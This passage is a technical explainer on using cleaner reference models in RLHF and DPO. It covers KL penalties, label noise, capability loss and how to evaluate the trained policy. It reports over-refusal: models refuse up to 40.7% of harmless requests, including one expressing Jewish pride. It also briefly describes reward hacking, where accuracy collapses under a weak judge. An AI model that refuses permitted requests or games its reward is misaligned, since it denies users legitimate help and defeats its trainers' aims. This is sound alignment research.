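Ackermann and colleagues prefer a method that needs no reference model and instead penalises the size of the reward gradient. This steers training directly towards the flat regions that resets reach indirectly. At each step, the software computes the gradient, shifts the weights slightly along it, computes the gradient again and uses the difference to correct the update. This raised the time for a policy update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, a small increase compared with the 7.4 seconds spent generating the responses.

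On AlpacaFarm, the gradient method beat the KL penalty at all three model sizes, with 59.2% against 52.8% for the largest. Ackermann and colleagues also trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on grade-school mathematics with a weak language model as the judge. True accuracy fell to 1.9% without any penalty, but reached 55.5% with a KL penalty and 67.8% with the gradient method. A team that uses the KL penalty only to prevent reward hacking could therefore consider replacing it. But the gradient method provides no clean distribution to train towards when the aim is to remove an inherited flaw. Ackermann and colleagues also warn that it might favour behaviour that the reward consistently overrates, since regions with such behaviour would also be flat.

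### How DPO uses the reference

DPO learns from a fixed set of response pairs, so the policy generates nothing during training. For each prompt x, the data contain a preferred response y_w and a rejected one y_l. Write Δ_θ for the policy's log-odds of the preferred response over the rejected one, and Δ_ref for the reference's. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(\beta(\Delta_\theta - \Delta_{\mathrm{ref}})\big)\big]$$

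where σ is the logistic function. The reference enters only through Δ_ref, which is a fixed number for each pair. It acts as an offset that sets the level from which DPO measures the policy's progress. A developer can compute all the offsets before training and then remove the reference from memory, which makes swapping it much cheaper than in reinforcement learning.

The offset also determines how much each pair contributes to an update, through the weight σ(β(Δ_ref − Δ_θ)). If the reference is a copy of the starting model, every pair starts with a weight of 0.5. The starting weights differ if the policy starts from the old weights and the reference is the clean model, with flaw rates of 20% and 0.2% respectively. A pair whose rejected response has the flaw then starts with a weight of 0.62 at β = 0.1, or 0.99 at β = 1. If a rater mistakenly preferred the flawed response, the pair starts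 at 0.38 or 0.01. A cleaner reference therefore gives more weight to correct labels about the flaw and less to mistaken ones, but at β = 0.01 it hardly changes either.

DPO uses the reference only on the pairs in the dataset, so it cannot directly penalise a flaw that none of them contain. The developer has to include pairs that show the flaw, and could get them by sampling the old model on the relevant prompts.

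The offset's effect also depends on how consistent the labels are. In *Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment*, Xu, Seyfioglu and Bouyarmane (2026) solve for how Δ_θ changes during an idealised version of training. If the labels are always consistent, Δ_θ keeps growing, at a rate that slows but never reaches zero. Under their equation, two runs that start from the same weights but use references 4.8 nats apart end up about 4.8 nats apart. But in one of their DPO runs, the log-odds reached 1,540 after 2,000 steps, so an extra 4.8 would make no practical difference on a pair like that.

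If a share ε of the labels is flipped, training instead settles at a finite level:

$$\Delta_\theta - \Delta_{\mathrm{ref}} = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$$

With 5% of labels flipped and β = 0.1, the policy stops about 29 nats above the reference. In experiments by Xu and colleagues, flipping 5% of labels cut the final log-odds from 1,041 to 114. IPO, a related method that replaces the logistic loss with a squared one, also aims for a fixed distance above the reference.

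A team that wants the reference to keep its influence could use IPO, or DPO with smoothed labels, which treats each label as slightly uncertain. Averaged over three models, both scored about one point below ordinary DPO on an instruction-following test. These runs used the usual reference, so they don't show whether either method makes a cleaner reference more effective.

### Stronger references in DPO

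Few experiments change the reference while keeping the starting model fixed, and some of those use DPO. The DPO experiments used references that were better at following instructions, not ones that lacked a particular flaw, so the results mainly show whether a policy can learn from a reference that isn't a copy of itself.

In an early study, Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024), in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, started from two supervised models with 7 billion parameters and tried three references for each. They chose the best β for every combination. The scores are win rates against GPT-4 on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark, corrected for answer length:

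| Starting model | Before DPO | Own copy as reference | Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 as reference | Llama-3-70B-Instruct as reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 7.57 | 16.25 | 20.25 | 15.37 |
| Tulu 2 7B | 8.50 | 10.46 | 7.85 | 11.17 |

The stronger reference helped only when it came from the same family. Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 and the Mistral starting model share a base model, while Tulu 2 is built on Llama 2. When Tulu 2 was trained with the Mistral reference, its score fell below its starting value, and at β = 0.1 or less its output degenerated. Liu and colleagues conclude that a reference has to be compatible with the policy, though they tested only four combinations and had no way to measure compatibility in advance.

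DPO needs only the total log-probability of each response, so the policy and reference models don't need to share a tokeniser. Tulu and Llama 3, for example, use different ones. However, using Llama 3 as the reference gave a gain of only 0.7 points, which is small given that the reference itself scored 34.40.

The best β was 1.0 with the compatible strong references, compared with 0.01 or 0.02 when the reference was a copy of the starting model. A strong penalty makes sense when the reference is already better than the policy. But the best Mistral policy scored 20.25, slightly below its reference's 20.55. A team with a clean reference of the same size should check whether the trained policy is any better, since using the reference directly might work just as well.

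Pan, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-DPO*, make the stronger reference from the policy itself. They train the starting model once with DPO, or with SimPO, a similar method that uses no reference. They then return to the original model and train it again with DPO, using the first result as the reference. Someone keeping old weights would use the same setup, but with a clean model as the reference instead of a first-round one.

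The Pre-DPO experiments used base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-7B. The second round raised the AlpacaEval 2 score by an average of 2.5 points over the first. Extra training did not cause the gain, since two passes of ordinary DPO took the same computation but scored 35.2 with the instruction-tuned Llama model, against 39.3 for Pre-DPO. The second round usually worked best with a larger β than the first, such as 0.05 or 0.2 instead of 0.005.

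This gain probably comes from the path of training, as with resets in reinforcement learning. The formula for the ideal end point does not explain it, because under that formula two rounds are equivalent to one with a slightly smaller β (0.0045 instead of 0.005 for the Llama base model), which should hardly matter. Pan and colleagues attribute the gain to the weights on the pairs, because the first-round model gives more weight to pairs that the policy can learn.

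The gain may be smaller for a reference made from other data. In another test, Pan and colleagues split the preference data into two halves. On one half, the score was 11.6 with the usual reference, 13.9 with a reference trained on the same half, and 12.9 with one trained on the other half. On the second half, the corresponding scores were 13.9, 14.1 and 13.8. A safety-tuned or filtered reference has usually not seen the preference pairs, so it may not also improve the weighting.

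Resetting the reference during DPO has given mixed results. Ackermann and colleagues found that it changed the win rate by less than two points in either direction on their summarisation task. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-Based Preference Optimization* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found that it raised AlpacaEval 2 scores by 1 to 8 points in all four settings tested.

### When the reference favours the rejected response

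The DPO loss can fall while the policy still favours the rejected response, the problem that Yang and colleagues identified. Suppose, for example, that the reference gives the rejected response a probability of 95% and the preferred one 5%, people choose the preferred one 73% of the time, and β is 1. The average loss starts at 0.69 and can fall to a minimum of 0.58, where the policy still produces the rejected response 87% of the time.

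If a cleaner reference gives the rejected response only 20%, the minimum loss is again 0.58, but the policy produces the preferred response 92% of the time. Developers therefore can't use the loss to tell which reference is better. They have to compare the policies' own probabilities or, better still, responses sampled from them.

If the labels follow the Bradley–Terry formula exactly, DPO and RLHF have the same optimum even when the reference is this bad, and both leave the rejected response ahead. Yang and colleagues argue that the two methods pursue different objectives with such a reference, which overstates the difference. In practice, DPO's gradient weakens as the policy moves away from the reference, so training can stall before the order of the two responses changes.

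Measurements by Liu and colleagues suggest this is common. After DPO at β = 0.1, their Mistral model had moved in the right direction relative to its reference on 71.8% of validation pairs, but it gave the preferred response the higher probability on only 49.5% of all validation pairs, up from 43.5% before training. Lowering β to 0.01 raised that figure to 60.5%. Some of these failures probably reflect length, since longer responses tend to have lower total probability whatever their quality.

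Yuan and colleagues call this stalling "premature satisfaction". In their example, β is 1, the reference's log-odds of the preferred response are −3, and the policy's log-odds have risen to −1. The pair's weight has already fallen to 0.12, although the policy still assigns a higher probability to the rejected response. A better reference reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. With a reference that had been through SimPO, about 45% of training pairs still had negative log-odds.

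Their remedy, HyPO, replaces Δ_ref with zero whenever it is negative. DPO then ignores the reference where it disagrees with the label, and otherwise works as usual. With the same starting model, data and settings, this raised the share of correctly ordered pairs from 55.9% to 60.4%. The full method also uses the SimPO-trained model as its reference. When Yuan and colleagues used the usual reference instead, scores for their two Llama-3 models fell by 4.1 points on average, so the SimPO-trained reference still helped after the correction.

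Yang and colleagues instead require a larger margin on pairs where the reference gives either response a low probability. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, their method scored 26.6 on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 25.1 for DPO. Their margin formula contains the reciprocal of a whole response's probability, which is extremely large for text of normal length, so anyone implementing it would need to rescale that term.

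Both corrections assume that the label is right and the reference is wrong, but with a clean reference the opposite may be true. If a rater has preferred a flawed response, a clean model's log-odds on that pair will be strongly negative, and ordinary DPO will give the pair little weight. HyPO would remove this protection and train the policy towards the flaw at full strength. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that their method can amplify wrong labels in this way. Before applying either correction, a team using a clean reference should read a sample of the pairs with the most negative log-odds and fix or remove any in which the preferred response contains the flaw.

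## What a cleaner reference costs in capability, and how to check the result

A reference model that makes a flaw rarer often makes some good responses rarer too, and the KL penalty discourages both in the same way. If a correct solution has a probability of 1% under the raw reference and 0.01% under the clean one, its log-odds are 4.6 nats lower under the clean one. At β = 0.1, it then needs about 0.46 more reward to reach the same final probability.

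If a checker awards 1 for that solution and 0 for anything else, the ideal policy at β = 0.1 produces it 99.6% of the time with the raw reference and 69% with the clean one. At β = 0.19, which held a rewarded flaw at 1% in the earlier example, it does so 66% and 2% of the time. Above about β = 0.22, training with the clean reference makes a policy that starts from the old weights produce the correct solution less often than it did before.

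### Whether training finds the good response

The formula for the ideal end point assumes that training can reach every response. In practice, as Huang and colleagues point out, a pass/fail reward contributes nothing to the gradient unless the batch contains a correct response. If the policy solves a problem 1% of the time, a group of eight responses has a 7.7% chance of containing a solution, and five passes through the prompts have a 33% chance of producing one. At a success rate of 0.01%, those chances are 0.08% and 0.4%.

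The policy's probabilities determine these chances, so they depend first on the starting model. A team that keeps the old weights and changes only the reference starts at 1% and avoids most of the problem early on, but one that also switches to the clean weights starts at 0.01%.

Average accuracy can hide a loss of coverage. Huang and colleagues measure coverage by the expected number of samples needed to see a best response, averaged over prompts. Suppose each sample from a model has a 50% chance of solving any of 99 prompts and a 1% chance of solving the 100th. The model needs about 3 samples per prompt on average. If cleaning cuts its chance on the last prompt to 0.01%, that average rises to about 102 samples, while average accuracy falls by 0.01 percentage points.

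Huang and colleagues also prove, for a simplified class of models, that repeatedly resetting the reference to the latest policy preserves coverage. But with a clean reference, resets need the precautions described earlier, or a rewarded flaw will return along with the lost solutions.

### The low-recall trap

In *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation*, Cha and Cho (2025) study a common practice that can leave developers with a low-coverage reference. Developers often shrink a model by training a small student on a larger teacher's outputs, then run preference training with the student as both starting model and reference. Distillation tends to keep the teacher's common outputs and lose its rare ones. Cha and Cho argue that the rare outputs are then hard for preference training to recover. They call this the low-recall trap, using "recall" to mean coverage.

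A policy that stays close to the student rarely produces behaviour the student has lost, so few examples of it enter the training data. Even when one does, the KL penalty makes it harder for training to make the behaviour common.

In DPO, the severity of the trap depends heavily on β. Suppose the reference gives the preferred response a probability of 0.01% and the rejected one 20%, and the policy starts as a copy of the reference. The pair's weight in training starts at 0.5. By the time the policy gives the two responses equal probability, that weight has fallen to 0.005 at β = 0.7, the value in Cha and Cho's language-model runs, but only to 0.32 at β = 0.1.

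Their first experiment used points on a plane instead of text, with a true distribution of eight equal clusters. They fitted a six-cluster model to samples from this distribution, then distilled it into a model with three or four clusters. The reward was highest at the centre of one chosen cluster. They compared aligning the six-cluster model before distilling it with distilling it first and then aligning the smaller model, and repeated each setting 20 times. The alignment algorithms were PPO (the usual one in classic RLHF), GRPO and DPO.

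Before alignment, points generated by the four-cluster and six-cluster models were equally plausible, with an average log-density of −2.27 under the true distribution. However, the six-cluster model fit samples from the true distribution better, assigning them an average log-density of −2.01, compared with −2.96 for the four-cluster model. The three-cluster model also produced fewer than half as many points close to the maximum reward.

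Aligning first gave higher reward and a better match to the target cluster than distilling first in nearly all settings, usually with less variation between repetitions. The models distilled first did not catch up with more training, and their reward soon levelled off. At β = 1 or more, distilling first sometimes gave wider overall coverage, but the model had only spread out its probability and did not recover the target cluster.

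The second experiment used SmolLM2, a family of small language models. Cha and Cho trained their high-coverage model, which has 360 million parameters, on ten million texts sampled from the 1.7-billion-parameter model. They then distilled the high-coverage model into a 135-million-parameter student, sampling at a temperature of 0.95, which slightly favours likely words. The reward measured how likely each text was under another 135-million-parameter model, distilled at a temperature of 0.8. Every text began with the word "The", and each result is an average of three runs.

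With PPO, aligning before distilling led to higher reward, a closer match to the target model and wider coverage. Even before the final distillation, the aligned 360-million-parameter model had higher reward and a closer match than the student that was distilled first. With DPO, aligning first again gave higher reward and a closer match, but distilling first kept slightly more coverage. The paper plots these results without giving numbers, so it is hard to say how large the advantage is.

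This comparison changed the starting model, the reference and the size of the aligned model at once, so the larger model's capacity might explain the result. Using the 360-million-parameter model as the reference when aligning the small student would show how much the reference matters by itself. The target is also a poor test of rare behaviour, because sampling at a low temperature favours common text.

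The extra reward needed to restore a good response is the same whether distillation, safety tuning, filtering or unlearning made it rare. The sampling problem applies mainly when the policy also starts from the clean weights, or when a strong KL penalty pulls it towards them.

Distillation is only an analogy for cleaning. Shrinking a model can reduce its rare outputs on every subject, whereas cleaning should do most of its damage near the flaw. That means borderline requests for a safety-tuned reference, and subjects close to the removed material for a filtered or unlearned one.

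A developer can check for this loss of capability before training by scoring correct solutions to the hardest prompts under both references, just as they would score known cheats. If switching references would add a KL penalty that cancels nearly all the reward for a correct answer, the candidate reference suppresses correct solutions too strongly at that β.

### Refusing harmless requests

Harmful requests in safety-tuning data also contain harmless wording. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) argues that models learn to treat some of this wording as a cue to refuse, and later refuse ordinary requests that use it.

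*The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) tested 21 open models, which refused between 0.26% and 40.7% of harmless requests. This rate had almost no correlation with how often the models complied with harmful requests (r = −0.03). On a benchmark of borderline requests, Qwen-2.5-7B refused 0.8% of the harmless ones and complied with 0.16% of the harmful ones, while Airavata-7B refused 40.7% and still complied with 11.7%. A model can therefore avoid complying with most harmful requests without refusing many harmless ones, and a high refusal rate is not evidence that a reference is clean.

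Llama-3-8B refused 11.1% of the harmless requests, a log refusal rate 2.7 nats higher than Qwen's. At β = 0.1, a gap of that size between references has the same effect as adding 0.27 to the reward for refusing. These two models would not be interchangeable references for the same policy, but two safety-tuned versions of a single model could differ by as much.

Changing the format of the training examples can reduce unnecessary refusals. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) reports that models trained only on explanations of why a request is harmful complied with many more requests that merely looked harmful than models trained on statements of refusal did. This held in all four model families, and compliance with harmful requests stayed low overall.

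### Losing reasoning and knowledge

Safety tuning can also damage a model's reasoning. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, fine-tuned all the weights of the reasoning model s1.1-32B on 1,000 safety examples for five passes. One dataset paired harmful questions with a short fixed thought and a refusal. The other, SafeChain, had long written reasoning. They measured accuracy on three mathematics and science benchmarks, and the share of harmful questions that got a harmful answer:

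| Model | Average reasoning accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned model, before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| Reasoning model | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| After tuning on short refusals | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| After tuning on SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |

Training on short refusals made the model much safer but worse at reasoning than it was before its reasoning training. SafeChain reduced accuracy less, but removed only about half of the harmful answers. On another model, LIMO32B, SafeChain lowered accuracy on hard science questions from 49.5% to 41.4%, while harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%. Accuracy fell least, by one percentage point, in a DeepSeek model closely related to the one that generated the SafeChain text. Huang, Hu and colleagues suggest that safety data close to a model's own outputs does less damage.

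These figures describe the tuned models themselves, which nobody used as KL references. A damaged reference could still hurt long reasoning, because the penalty adds up over tokens. If cleaning lowers the reference's log-probability by an average of 0.02 nats per token on good solutions, a 5,000-token solution loses 100 nats. Even at β = 0.001, that increases the penalty by 0.1 in reward units.

A smaller update can avoid most of the damage to reasoning. Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, used LoRA to train three reasoning models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on similar short refusals. The models became about as safe as with full fine-tuning and kept nearly all their reasoning ability, even when the update was rank one, the smallest LoRA allows. The advantage disappeared when they safety-tuned an ordinary instruction-following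 model, so it may not extend beyond reasoning models.

LoRA also suits a reference because both models can share one copy of the original weights if the policy trains through LoRA too. The software can then switch between their added weights.

Filtering and unlearning carry a different risk: they can remove harmless knowledge close to the target topic. The blocklist in *Deep Ignorance* flagged many harmless documents, so a model filtered with it alone is trained on less ordinary biology. General benchmarks can easily miss such a gap. MMLU, the general-knowledge test that Lee and colleagues used to check what their unlearned Gemma model had retained, covers 57 subjects, so a fall of 30 points in one subject lowers the average by only about half a point. A developer who removes dangerous virology should therefore test the model's knowledge of ordinary virology separately.

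### Dialect and identity

Cleaning can also harm particular groups of users. In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) used four methods to reduce GPT-2's toxicity. One fine-tuned the model on non-toxic text, and the others steered or filtered its output. The researchers then compared how well the models handled harmless tweets in African-American English, tweets that mentioned minority identities, and tweets in what they call White-aligned English.

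The measure was perplexity, which rises as a model assigns lower probability to real text. One of the steering methods multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on harmless White-aligned English and by 4.3 on harmless tweets mentioning minority identities. Another method widened the gap between dialects as detoxification got stronger. Perplexity on African-American English was about three times that on White-aligned English for the original model, and nearly 400 times for the most strongly detoxified version. Crowdworkers also rated the detoxified models' continuations as worse when the prompt was in African-American English, especially at staying on topic.

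Xu, Pathak and colleagues trace the problem to the toxicity labels. Annotators unfamiliar with the dialect often mistook it for toxic language, and many truly toxic comments contain identity terms because they attack minorities. A detector trained on such labels therefore treats the dialect and the identity terms themselves as signs of toxicity.

With a KL penalty, this bias would affect training. A fourfold rise in perplexity means each token loses about 1.4 nats of log-probability on average. If the detoxified model were the reference, at β = 0.1 a harmless 20-token reply mentioning a minority identity would receive 2.9 less reward than with the raw reference, compared with 1.5 less for a reply in White-aligned English.

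A related pattern persists in models newer than GPT-2. Al Hasan and Biswas found that Llama-3.1-8B refused 8.6% of harmless prompts in a dataset about demographic groups, and 16.3% of those referring to Jewish people. One refused prompt simply expressed pride in being Jewish.

### Closeness to a clean reference and forgetting

The link between forgetting and KL divergence that Lambert reports comes from *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025). The R² of 0.96 is from a toy experiment in which a small network learned to tell odd digits from even and gradually forgot how to recognise clothing. For language models, R² was 0.71.

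Reinforcement learning caused less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning even without a KL penalty, so the result doesn't show that adding the penalty would reduce forgetting further.

Later tests found a weaker connection. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.52 (R² of about 0.27) across models, methods and datasets. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) reports a moderate positive correlation on one dataset and a correlation that was often negative on another, but it had only six runs for each combination of model and task.

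All three studies measured distance from the starting model. With a separate clean reference, the penalty measures distance from a different model, and a policy that matches the clean reference exactly has lost whatever the clean reference lost. The point can be made precise with an inequality that *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) uses to bound forgetting. If J is a model's average score on a task, between 0 and 1, then

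$$J_{\text{raw}} - J_{\pi} \;\le\; \big(J_{\text{raw}} - J_{\text{clean}}\big) + \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{clean}})}$$

The bracketed term is the damage that cleaning did to the reference, and staying close to that reference does not reduce it. For s1.1-32B and its version tuned on short refusals, this damage is 31 percentage points. The square-root term adds 10 points at a divergence of 0.02 nats and 100 points at 2 nats, where the bound no longer limits anything. The divergence over whole responses can easily exceed 2 nats, so a developer has to test the old skills directly.

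### Testing the trained policy

The comparison needs a control trained with the old reference, from the same starting model and with the same prompts, reward and number of steps. The developer should train controls at several values of β and choose which ones to compare, because at the same β a separate clean reference may reduce the flaw simply by slowing all learning.

Comparing runs with equal task reward shows whether the clean reference leaves less of the flaw for the same amount of learning. If the reward favours the flaw, the control can earn reward through the flaw instead of learning the task, so it is better to compare runs with equal true task performance. Comparing runs with equal KL divergence from the starting model shows whether the benefit remains for the same amount of drift.

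Each setting needs several random seeds, because runs with identical settings can give very different results, as they did in Li and colleagues' small experiment. Three seeds per reference is a sensible minimum, with more if the results overlap.

The developer should then run these tests on the new policy and the control:

- **The flaw on familiar and new prompts.** The new prompts should include kinds of prompt that training never used. Distinguishing a rate of 1% from one of 2% takes about 2,300 independent responses from each policy, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.
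- **Return of the flaw after brief fine-tuning.** Both policies should train on the same small dataset without a KL penalty, with measurements at several points, as in Lee and colleagues' relearning tests of UNDO. Harmless data is enough if the developer keeps control of the weights. If other people will be able to fine-tune the model, the data should also include examples of the flaw.
- **Success in one attempt and in many.** Researchers write Pass@N for the share of problems that a model solves at least once in N attempts.
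- **Refusal of harmless requests.** The prompts should include different dialects and mentions of different groups.
- **Other skills.** These should include subjects close to the removed material as well as unrelated ones.

Measuring success over many attempts can reveal a capability loss that barely changes the single-attempt score. If a problem's success rate falls from 1% to 0.01%, the chance of solving it in 1,024 attempts falls from nearly 100% to 10%. If a fifth of a benchmark's problems are like this, Pass@1 falls by 0.2 percentage points and Pass@1024 by 18. The benchmark's answers must be hard to guess, since a model with a thousand guesses would get most multiple-choice questions right.

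A fall in Pass@1024 doesn't by itself show that the clean reference caused it, so the fair comparison is with the control as well as the starting model. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma-3-12B-IT on mathematics with GRPO. The most common result was higher Pass@1 and lower Pass@1024 than before training. But on one puzzle that the base model rarely solved, Qwen's Pass@1 rose from 3.8% to 9.9% and its Pass@1024 from 34% to 51%.

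Their results on other skills support the same conclusion. After identical mathematics training, the Qwen and Gemma models changed in opposite directions on many unrelated tasks, so a team can't assume that side effects found with one model will appear in another. The kind of new skill also matters. Kaczér and colleagues' penalised models learned Faroese question answering but not redefined arithmetic, so a test task that resembles what the reference already does may not reveal how much the penalty limits learning.

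Refusals can be checked with the XSTest benchmark, which has 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones and 200 unsafe prompts. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) reports rates separately for the two groups, along with the variation across eight responses per prompt. It also labels refusal and harm separately, because a response that doesn't refuse may still be harmless. Al Hasan and Biswas used two language models as judges, which agreed well about refusals of harmless prompts but much less about harmful compliance. A developer should read a sample of the responses that the judges disagree on.

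### When to return to the old reference

The developer should decide how much capability loss is acceptable before seeing any results. The clearest reason to return to the original reference is that the cleaner one doesn't lower the flaw rate below the control's at equal task performance, after accounting for variation between seeds.

Other failures may justify a repair first. If the flaw becomes rarer only on familiar prompts, the team can apply the penalty to a wider range of prompts. If Pass@1 stays steady but Pass@1024 falls well below the control's, a smaller β or a mixture of the old and clean references may recover the missing solutions. An equal mixture gives the solution in the opening example a probability of about 0.1%, which halves the extra reward it needs, but also makes the flaw more common. If neither adjustment keeps both the flaw and the loss of coverage within the limits,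 the team should go back.

If the fine-tuned model refuses more harmless requests, the team needs a better safety-tuned reference, perhaps one trained with LoRA or on explanations instead of refusals. If harmful answers are also at least as common as before, there is no reason to keep the current reference. If the flaw returns after brief harmless fine-tuning as fast as in the control, the benefit won't last through another training stage, and the team needs to repair the starting weights instead.

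Undoing the switch to a cleaner reference means training again from the original starting model. If only the old reference were restored and the current policy were kept, the policy would regain the flaw sooner than the good solutions it has almost stopped producing.
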